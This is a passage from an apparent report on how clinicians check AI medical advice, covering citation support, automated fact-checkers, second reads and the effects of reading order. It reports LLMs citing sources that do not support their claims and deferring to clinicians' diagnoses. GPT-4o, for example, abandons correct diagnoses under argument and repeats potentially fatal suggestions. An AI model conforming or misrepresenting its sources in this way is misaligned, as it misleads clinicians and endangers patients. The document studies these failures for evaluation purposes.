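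The audit counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 91% precision for this automated method, so some of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably real. Even if all were invented, they would be only about one in 24,000 of the references audited. For now, a doctor is far more likely to meet an invented reference in an LLM's answer than in a published paper. The trend matters most for review articles, because guideline committees and AI systems both rely on them. Their rate of invented references was 57% higher than that of other papers.

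### Does the source support the claim?

The paper by Granger and colleagues does not support the AI system's sentence about apixaban. It reports fewer strokes and less bleeding with apixaban than with warfarin, but that result is for the whole apixaban group. Fewer than 5% of that group took 2.5 mg, and they did so because they met two of the three criteria for the lower dose, not because they were over 80. The abstract alone would be enough to make the doctor suspicious, since it gives the trial dose as 5 mg twice daily.

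The cited paper therefore exists but does not support the recommendation. The mistake is easy to overlook because the paper is famous and concerns the right drug and disease.

Wu and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of citation support using SourceCheckup, a program they present in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They put 800 medical questions to seven LLMs. The program split each answer into statements, collected the sources cited for them, and had an LLM judge whether the sources supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments broadly agreed with the program's.

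Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Trade-press coverage, such as Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, repeated this result widely. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Peng and Feng cite the study as evidence that a valid link does not ensure a fully supported answer, even when the model retrieves documents.

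The failure rates for statements and for whole answers are easy to confuse, but the rate for answers can be high even when the rate for statements is fairly low. If 10% of statements lacked support, and these were scattered at random, an answer of seven statements would be fully supported only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

GPT-4o's unsupported statements, however, were probably concentrated in certain answers. If the 30% of statements that were unsupported had been spread randomly, only 17% of five-statement answers would have had none, but about half of GPT-4o's answers had none. If they were concentrated this way, a doctor who finds one bad citation has reason to distrust the others in the same answer more than usual.

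A statement that its cited source doesn't support may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training and then attached an unsuitable source. SourceCheckup measures the link between a statement and its source, so its results aren't error rates for medical advice. Human authors also attach unsuitable sources to claims. Peoples, Østbye and Yan estimate that up to 25% of citations in the general scientific literature are inaccurate. A doctor who follows an LLM's citation to a review article may find the claim there, but with a further citation that doesn't support it.

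There is less evidence about the products that clinicians use most. In July 2026, Pharmacy Times found only two studies in PubMed of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information. In one, by Ipema and colleagues, three pharmacists used a 25-point quality scale to score the answers that OpenEvidence and four other chatbots gave to 30 questions. Pharmacists had already answered all the questions, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' answers with theirs. However, a score for a whole answer is of limited use for tracing a recommendation to the literature, because it doesn't show which sentence departs from which source.

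In a University of Wisconsin–Madison study, Paije Wilson and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence a set of questions about drug treatment. They found inaccuracies both in its answers and in its summaries of sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group of Wisconsin health librarians. A reader can catch a bad summary by opening the source, but needs a different check to catch an answer that accurately repeats a wrong or outdated source.

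### Does the source apply to this patient?

Suppose the AI system had written a more careful sentence: "In ARISTOTLE, patients who met two of three criteria took apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily." The paper supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't justify giving this woman 2.5 mg, because she meets only one criterion.

To find this out, her doctor has to compare her with the people in the study. The details are usually in the methods section, under the eligibility criteria and the description of the treatment, and summaries often leave them out. The doctor should also look at the comparison group. Everyone in ARISTOTLE took an anticoagulant, so the trial can help the doctor choose between apixaban and warfarin but is poor evidence that she should take either.

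The fewest measurements exist for whether a source fits a particular patient. Seifi and Seyfi checked bibliographic details, and SourceCheckup compares a statement with a source, but neither required assessing that fit. Fit is harder to score because experts may disagree about how much a difference between the patient and the people studied matters. For example, a doctor can reasonably treat an 82-year-old based on a trial whose patients had an average age of 70, but nobody can say exactly how recent a bleed must be for the trial not to apply to her.

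*Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes an early attempt to help clinicians check AI suggestions against published studies, which predates most current products. Yang and colleagues first studied how clinicians check one another's suggestions and found that they often refer to published studies. The team then built a prototype that used GPT-3 to find literature for and against an AI system's suggestion, including evidence on whether it applied to the particular patient. Clinicians from three disease areas tried the design and responded well, but the study did not show that it improved patients' treatment.

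Yang and colleagues showed clinicians evidence against an answer as well as evidence for it, whereas an ordinary reference list normally contains only the papers behind the answer. In the apixaban case, this kind of display could have put the dose criteria next to the patient's weight and creatinine.

### Automated claim-by-claim checks

Doctors in a clinic rarely have time to check every sentence by hand. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, just seeing citations may lead users to stop checking instead of opening the sources. Software can do some of the checking.

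The system by Vladika and colleagues uses atomic fact-checking, which breaks an answer into the smallest statements that can be verified separately. It works as follows:

1. An LLM (GPT-4o in the main tests) answers a question with the help of retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves new passages, and the LLM labels the fact true or false.
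4. The LLM rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The doctor can then see the passage behind each fact, which is much easier to check than a list of papers at the end. Medical experts examined the results on four sets of questions:

| Questions | False facts caught | Flags that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
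| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 on prostate cancer, used for tuning | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real tumour-board cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the questions the team used to adjust the system, so the other three rows are a better guide to how it performs on new questions. In those rows, the checker missed about half of the false facts. It still improved half of the tumour-board answers, which had the most errors to correct.

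The abstract reports a much more favourable detection rate of 80% for hallucinations (statements that contradict established knowledge). In the detailed results, the rate is 50% on the tuning questions, 38% on the other cancer questions, 25% on the tumour-board cases and 0% in neurology. Hallucinations made up at most about 2% of the facts in any set, so each of these percentages is based on a handful of examples and could easily have been different.

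Catching more errors also means raising more false alarms. When the researchers gave the LLM four worked examples instead of none, the share of false facts it caught rose from 44% to 78%, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. They accepted the extra false alarms because the rewriting step could dismiss them, but in the tumour-board cases, 17% of the true facts that the checker wrongly flagged became false when the LLM rewrote them.

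Splitting an answer into small facts can hide an error in how they fit together. Suppose the statements "the patient is 82", "apixaban lowers the risk of stroke" and "2.5 mg twice daily is a recommended dose of apixaban for some patients with atrial fibrillation" are all true. A checker could approve all three and still miss a wrong dose, unless it also tested the statement that this patient qualifies for that dose. Because the system treats the doctor's question as a source, the checker would also accept an error in the patient's details, such as a weight typed as 57 kg instead of 70.

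Yesil Science reports much better detection with Chain-of-Verification, the method in the preprint by Shin and colleagues. An LLM runs a series of checks on each reference. Experts had already classified 270 references, 62 of them as problematic. The method caught 60 of the 62, including every invented reference and every wrong identifier. It wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good references (a specificity of 98.6%), so about 95% of its flags were correct.

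The gap between 97% and about 50% probably reflects how much the two tasks differ in difficulty. Checking whether a PubMed number leads to the right paper means comparing two short records, while checking whether a medical statement is true means finding the relevant passage and interpreting it correctly, which is where the original answer may have gone wrong. Automated checks are therefore considerably more dependable for confirming that a source exists than for confirming that a medical statement is true.

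### Evidence grades

OpenEvidence introduced a different aid, EvidenceGrade, in July 2026. TechTarget relayed the company's description of how it works. The software first decides whether a question involves a clear claim about evidence, which excludes simple definitions and requests for summaries. If it does, the software rates each paper in the answer for quality, certainty and relevance, and grades it from A to D. An A means that the evidence comes from rigorous systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. A D can mean that the evidence comes from animal or laboratory studies and that a doctor should not rely on it.

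The company says it based the feature on GRADE, a method that the WHO and many guideline committees use. Committees normally use GRADE to give a single rating to all the evidence on one outcome of a treatment, whereas EvidenceGrade rates each cited paper separately. A doctor could therefore see an A for one excellent paper without learning that other studies contradicted it.

A paper's grade also doesn't show whether the answer reports the paper correctly. ARISTOTLE, a large randomised trial, would deserve a high grade, but the AI system's sentence about 2.5 mg would still misrepresent it. The relevance rating might reveal a poor match with the patient, but that would depend on how much of her history the doctor had typed in.

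OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point and a complement to expert appraisal. Independent tests would be valuable, partly because of the company's record. A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence on several medical benchmarks. The company disputed the methods and accused the researchers of a conflict of interest.

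Days later, OpenEvidence approached a researcher in San Francisco about a new study, supplied the data, paid the respondents and helped plan the data collection, according to STAT reporting relayed by TechTarget. The resulting preprint ranked OpenEvidence first on every measure. The company did not disclose its role, so a reader who knew only the study's design could not have taken that role into account.

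### What a perfect citation leaves open

Suppose the AI system now corrects the dose to 5 mg and cites ARISTOTLE for the comparison with warfarin. The source exists, supports the sentence and matches the dose this woman would have taken in the trial, but her doctor still needs to know what the system left out.

Checking the papers an AI cites does not show whether it missed important ones. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested four AI tools and PubMed on cardiology topics. Three heart-rhythm specialists rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them. ChatGPT-5 performed best, and about 90% of the articles it found were relevant, but it found only 60% of the references the specialists considered most important. The weakest tool, Scite, found 10%.

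When researchers compared the papers ChatGPT-5 found with those in systematic reviews by human experts, the two sets overlapped by only 42%. Some of the papers that only ChatGPT-5 found may have been useful additions, since human reviewers also miss things. Rewording the request made no significant difference, so a doctor can't count on it to find the papers the tool missed. An answer could cite three real, accurately described studies in favour of restarting an anticoagulant after a bleed and omit a fourth that found more repeat bleeding.

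The studies may also be weak. The guideline's advice on restarting the drug after a major gastrointestinal bleed rests on non-randomised evidence. If doctors mainly restarted it in patients with milder bleeds, the results would be confounded by bleed severity, even if they were cited accurately.

Randomised trials avoid that problem but often leave out the patients about whom doctors are least certain. AVERROES, the other large trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation, compared the drug with aspirin in patients for whom warfarin was unsuitable. It excluded anyone who had had a serious bleed in the previous six months (Connolly et al., 2011, *Apixaban in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*). This woman bled six weeks ago. If her bleed was serious, she could not have entered the trial, and her doctor could not rely on even a flawless citation to it when deciding whether to start the drug now.

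## Second reads by another clinician or another model

When guidelines and published studies don't address a question or don't settle it, a doctor can ask a colleague or another AI system for a second read before acting. The value of that read depends largely on whether the second reader would make the same mistakes as the first.

### Who sees what, and when

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where two people often read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the UK, two readers assess the images separately and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Imperial College London. Other readers then settle disagreements through arbitration. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others review every proposed recall.

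AI systems can take part in a second read in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who sees what, and when | Who settles a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent double reading | Each reader judges the case without the other's answer | A third reader, a pair of readers or a panel |
| Clinician first, then AI | The clinician records a judgement, then sees the AI output | The same clinician, who may revise the judgement |
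| AI first, then clinician | The clinician sees the AI output before making a judgement | The same clinician |
| Second model as reviewer | The second model receives the case, with or without the first answer | The clinician, or a model that merges the answers |

Software can hide the AI's estimate until clinicians have recorded their own judgment. In one version of the radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists had to make a provisional diagnosis before they could click a button to reveal the AI estimate. In the other version, they saw the X-ray and the estimate together.

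An AI system can also be a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Any examination with an AI score above a set level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

### The chance that both readers miss

Suppose that each of two readers misses 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the chance is higher:

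P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m) = 0.04 + 0.16r

Here m is each reader's miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one reader's miss doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same case, and if r is 1, they always miss the same cases.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
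| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Several things can raise r. Two models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same outdated rule, such as the 2015 treatment threshold for hepatitis B. Two readers given the same incomplete history will lack the same information. A reader who sees the first answer may adopt it or stop looking. Some cases are hard, so even readers who never communicate tend to miss the same ones.

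Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, deliberately showed second readers the first reader's marks. The first reader, either a radiologist or an AI system, missed the cancer in 52 of 368 readings of affected breasts. The second reader missed it in 32 of those 52 (62%), but in only 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had found it (4%). The correlation between the two readers' misses was therefore about 0.6. These counts can't separate the effect of seeing the marks from the effect of faint tumours that anyone might miss.

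An AI system that is no more accurate than a person can still be a useful second reader if it misses different cases. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), the developer's own account, reports that Google's mammography system flagged 25% of the interval cancers that two human readers had missed. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screenings, after a normal result. But in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of the same system, pairs of human readers found 40 cancers that a human reader and the AI system together missed, 35 of them high-risk.

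In the formula, a case counts as caught if either reader flags it. This rule also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients, independently, 19% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. Screening programmes use arbitration partly to reduce false alarms.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

The same arithmetic shows how far a doctor can trust two matching answers. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, and each reader is right 80% of the time:

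| Correlation r | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance of being right if they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Agreement between independent readers raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 94%. As r rises, the readers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At r = 1, the second read adds nothing, even though the doctor would see the readers agree every time. Agreement between independent readers is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two mistaken readers would seldom choose the same wrong one.

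When two equally accurate readers disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. Their disagreement is a good reason to look for more information before acting, rather than to switch to the second answer. If the second reader were right 90% of the time and the first 80%, with independent errors, the second would be right in 69% of their disagreements.

A trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system that interprets lung tissue slides, shows why a rise in agreement is hard to interpret. In this crossover trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists judged 658 cases both with and without the system, at least four weeks apart, so each served as their own comparison. With AI assistance, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Agreement among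 the pathologists, measured by kappa, rose from 0.55 to 0.76.

Some of that increase could come from eight people following the same output, including when it was wrong. But more accurate readers also agree more often, even when they work independently. For a question with two equally common answers, two independent readers would have a kappa of about 0.44 at the lower accuracy and 0.70 at the higher one. Greater accuracy could therefore explain most of the increase, though the comparison is rough because some of the trial's tasks had more than two answers. Whatever the cause, agreement between two pathologists who have both used PulmoFoundation isn't an independent check on its output.

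### The arbiter

Arbitration helps only if the arbiter usually chooses the right side. If two independent readers are each right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases and they disagree in 32%. The final accuracy is 64% plus the part of that 32% that the arbiter decides correctly. An arbiter who is right in 90% of disagreements raises accuracy to 93%. One who is right in half of them leaves it at 80%, the same as a single reader, and one who is right in only 40% lowers it to 77%.

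An arbiter with less information about the case than either reader can easily fall below 50%. For example, a senior doctor who reads two short opinions without examining the patient or opening the scan may favour the more confident opinion or the one from the more familiar source. A model that merges two written answers without the original record has the same limitation.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of real arbiters in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader's decision with that of Google's AI system. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs under each centre's usual rules, and could see the first reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked.

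| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not flagged before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The cancer figures look low because they include every cancer found during 39 months of follow-up, including some that no reader detected at the original screening. Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI system flagged a share of the cancers almost ten percentage points higher than the two human readers did. The arbiters rejected many false alarms, but they also removed most of that advantage. They overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next screening.

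Some of the 93 cases were not clear mistakes by the arbiters. Of the 84 with a recorded tumour location, the AI system had marked the wrong place in 36, so it had recalled a woman who had cancer, but for the wrong reason. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, so the arbiters apparently had the right evidence and rejected it.

Earlier mammograms give a human reviewer information that can justify overruling an AI system. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, an AI system flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers dismissed over half of these cases after looking at earlier images. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

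More arbitration also takes time. Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second reader increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall. They still estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% to 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read.

### MASAI and cancers found between screenings

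The MASAI trial in Sweden is stronger evidence about whether such arrangements benefit screening, because it randomised women and followed them for two years. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they did not read independently of it.

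*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the trial's earlier detection results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
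| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did establish that AI-supported reading was not much worse, since the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers.

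Sensitivity, calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, rose by a statistically significant amount. But detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the improvement came from additional cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial's endpoints did not include deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of such harmless cancers).

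MASAI tested the whole arrangement, so its results can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks. AI findings in breast screening are also easier to check than most AI recommendations, because the question is narrow and biopsies and follow-up eventually provide a reference standard.

### Does it matter who goes first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested reading order on broader diagnostic problems. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, to see an AI opinion either before or after forming their own. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its conclusions with the doctor's, list agreements and disagreements, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctor made the final decision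 in both groups.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors in the AI-second group, not from a separate randomised group, so part of their seven-point gain could come from thinking about the case again. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. However, the doctors who saw the AI opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

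That advantage doesn't show that the AI should always go first. The AI alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so any arrangement that led doctors to follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. With a less accurate system, following it more closely could lower them. Even with this AI, scores in the AI-second group for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (8%) after the second opinion, though they rose in 52 (36%).

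*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared two workflows and found that accuracy improved substantially whether doctors consulted the AI system after reaching a diagnosis or during their reasoning. But the doctors in the two workflows differed in experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when they consulted the system.

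Clinicians who record a correct judgement first can still abandon it after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after inaccurate AI advice.

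The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number or opinion that one has already seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice would be 0.5. A weight near 0.5 can be sensible if the advice is independent and about as accurate as the pathologist. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, the AI estimate had more influence. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

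Some of the 7% may be ordinary variation, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. The experiment did not measure how often experts changed their answers on a second reading without advice.

Readers can be more critical of an opinion when they know where it came from. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after an AI reading as after a human reading that was equally right or wrong, mainly because they removed more of the AI system's false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI system or a person raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the second readers removed.

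### When a model receives the clinician's answer

The first answer can influence an AI system as well as a person. Everett and colleagues looked for this effect in 58 cases from their trial. The AI output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% of those where the AI had gone first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the doctor's answer while forming its own.

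In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published case records. Each variant answered first from the record alone and then with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps added. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

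When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 variants included it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying. The variants included the correct diagnosis less often when the list omitted it, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 of them. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while one setting of Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no change. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

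A doctor who enters a diagnosis and then asks the model for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back, worded as if it came from a separate analysis. This raises r in the joint-miss formula, because the model becomes more likely to miss a diagnosis when the doctor has missed it.

Arguing with a model may reveal little about whether its diagnosis is right. Lopez and colleagues gave models that had chosen a wrong diagnosis arguments for the right one, and gave models that had chosen the right diagnosis plausible arguments for a wrong one. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in 100% of cases in the first group and 97% in the second, so its agreement after an argument is almost no evidence of who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its diagnosis in about 27% of cases in the first group and 6% in the second, so it was much harder to mislead but usually kept its wrong diagnoses.

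The simplest remedy is to get the model's answer before entering one's own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that readily conform to the clinician's opinion. In tests on three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident also recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. A third remedy is to run the same case many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Over 20 runs, this reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. The filter removes errors that vary from run to run, but not those that a model makes nearly every time, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

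A panel of AI "specialists" has a similar weakness. In *AI Consilium*, a preprint by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), each of eight models wrote opinions in several medical roles and then merged them through rounds of review. Every specialist on a panel was therefore the same model with different instructions, and all of them shared the same training. When the models followed a structured format, another LLM, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the merged reports higher than the first specialist opinion on all five criteria applied to both. Bokov and colleagues warn that consensus is not a measure of quality, and cite research in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

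### A pharmacist reviews the apixaban advice

In the apixaban case, the doctor could ask a pharmacist for a second read. Asking "Is 2.5 mg twice daily all right for her?" would reveal the AI system's answer and invite the pharmacist to approve it. The check would be more independent if the doctor sent the patient's age, weight, creatinine and medication list and asked for the correct dose. Unless the patient took an interacting drug, the pharmacist would arrive at 5 mg, and the doctor could settle the disagreement by applying the two-of-three rule, without an arbiter.

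The date is harder to check with a second read. If the pharmacist's record also lacked the cause of the bleed, agreement that she should start now would add little, because both opinions would be missing the same information. A senior cardiologist with the same record would be no better able to settle the question. The doctor would learn more from whoever treated the bleed and knows what caused it.

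## How clinicians check suggestions in daily practice

Guidelines, cited papers and second opinions can catch a wrong recommendation only if someone consults them. Researchers can count how often clinicians ask an AI system for advice, because the software records each question, but they mostly have to rely on clinicians' own accounts of what they do with the answers.

### How often clinicians ask, and about what

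On 15 October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use an AI system to answer medical questions. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to the blog post Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Of those clinicians, 556,200 were physicians. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives the growth over the period:

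| | Start of 2024 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians active in the month | 355 | 703,265 |
| Questions per active clinician per month | 18 | 39.5 |
| Active clinicians who returned the next month | about 70% | 90% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 6,400 questions in January 2024 and 27.8 million in June 2026. The service received more than 42 million in September, according to the Brazilian news article *OpenEvidence*.

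OpenEvidence supplied the study's data, with identifying details removed, and employs three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the research. The JAMA Network also licenses content to the company, as the French-language blog post *OpenEvidence* points out. High usage figures are good publicity for the company, but the researchers made no claim about whether its answers were correct.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains that researchers used an LLM to sort physicians' questions to AI by purpose and topic. They classified a sample of 38.8 million questions, according to the news site Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, more than twice the 13.9% for diagnosis, and claims about treatment are harder to check. Physicians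 sent 172.1 million questions in total, so about 57 million concerned treatment if the sample was representative.

Many of the questions fell outside the physician's own specialty, from 35% for cancer and blood specialists to 88% for emergency physicians. The share was about 70% for surgeons and 73% for anaesthetists. The figure for emergency physicians probably overstates how unfamiliar the subjects were to them. They treat heart attacks and asthma every day, so a question classified as cardiology can still be routine for them. A surgeon who asks about a diabetes drug is more likely to be unfamiliar with the subject.

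### Five checks that clinicians describe

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in south-western Germany. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference work. Few mentioned OpenEvidence, which has withdrawn from the EU and the UK, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*. The researchers counted how many trainees described each way of checking an answer:

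| Check | Trainees who described it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing with guidelines or standard reference works | 12 |
| Judging it against their own knowledge | 9 |
| Checking the sources the AI gave | 6 |
| Questioning the AI further | 6 |

Four also said they discard an answer if a contradiction persists. These figures count people regardless of how often they check, so a trainee who consults a guideline once a month counts the same as one who does it for every patient.

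Doctors elsewhere describe much the same methods. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with 15 primary care physicians, eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States. The physicians said they checked answers by relying on personal knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, asking the model more questions and looking at its references. One Dutch doctor said you have to use your own "smart brain" to tell a suitable answer from a strange one.

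For *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (2026), Kerman, Siden and colleagues asked 22 American generalists from inpatient and outpatient settings to work through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4, then interviewed them. The doctors used what they already knew to decide which parts of the output were relevant, an approach the researchers call "physician as filter". How far they trusted an answer depended on their own knowledge of the subject, and they were especially wary when the chatbot gave no references.

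The other checks vary in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Questioning the model is quick but can easily mislead. One German trainee described telling the AI their own view and asking what it thought. The AI's agreement is weak evidence that the view is right if the model changes its answer in response to almost any argument, as GPT-4o did in tests by Lopez and colleagues.

Some doctors judge a source by its reputation. A Dutch doctor in the study by Super and colleagues uses Perplexity, an AI search service, because it lists its sources, and he becomes suspicious of an answer if it cites one he considers unreliable. This can expose a poor source, but it won't catch a reliable source cited for a claim it doesn't support. A doctor interviewed by The New York Times was reassured that OpenEvidence draws only on high-quality, peer-reviewed information. That may be a good reason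 to choose the product, but it doesn't help him tell which answers are wrong, because it applies equally to all of them.

Opening the source is a stronger check. Emergency physician Kassel Galaty told NBC News that they usually click through to the papers, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*.

Comparing the answer with a guideline or reference work is also a stronger check, as long as the reference is independent of the AI system. One trainee said that the Amboss AI uses only Amboss's own material, so looking up its answer in Amboss would not reveal a mistake in that material.

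In the apixaban case, the three quickest checks could all miss the error. The 2.5 mg dose may look plausible to anyone who doesn't remember the full rule, the model might keep or change its answer when questioned, and the cited trial is well known. The doctor would have to open the paper or look up the rule to find the error.

### What the surveys add

The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of clinicians verify AI output, largely by consulting databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by clicking on citations. It also reports that 73% feel somewhat or very confident that they can judge an answer's clinical validity without an outside source. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it benefits commercially if clinicians believe AI answers need checking against a trusted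 reference. The company's summary does not give the sample size.

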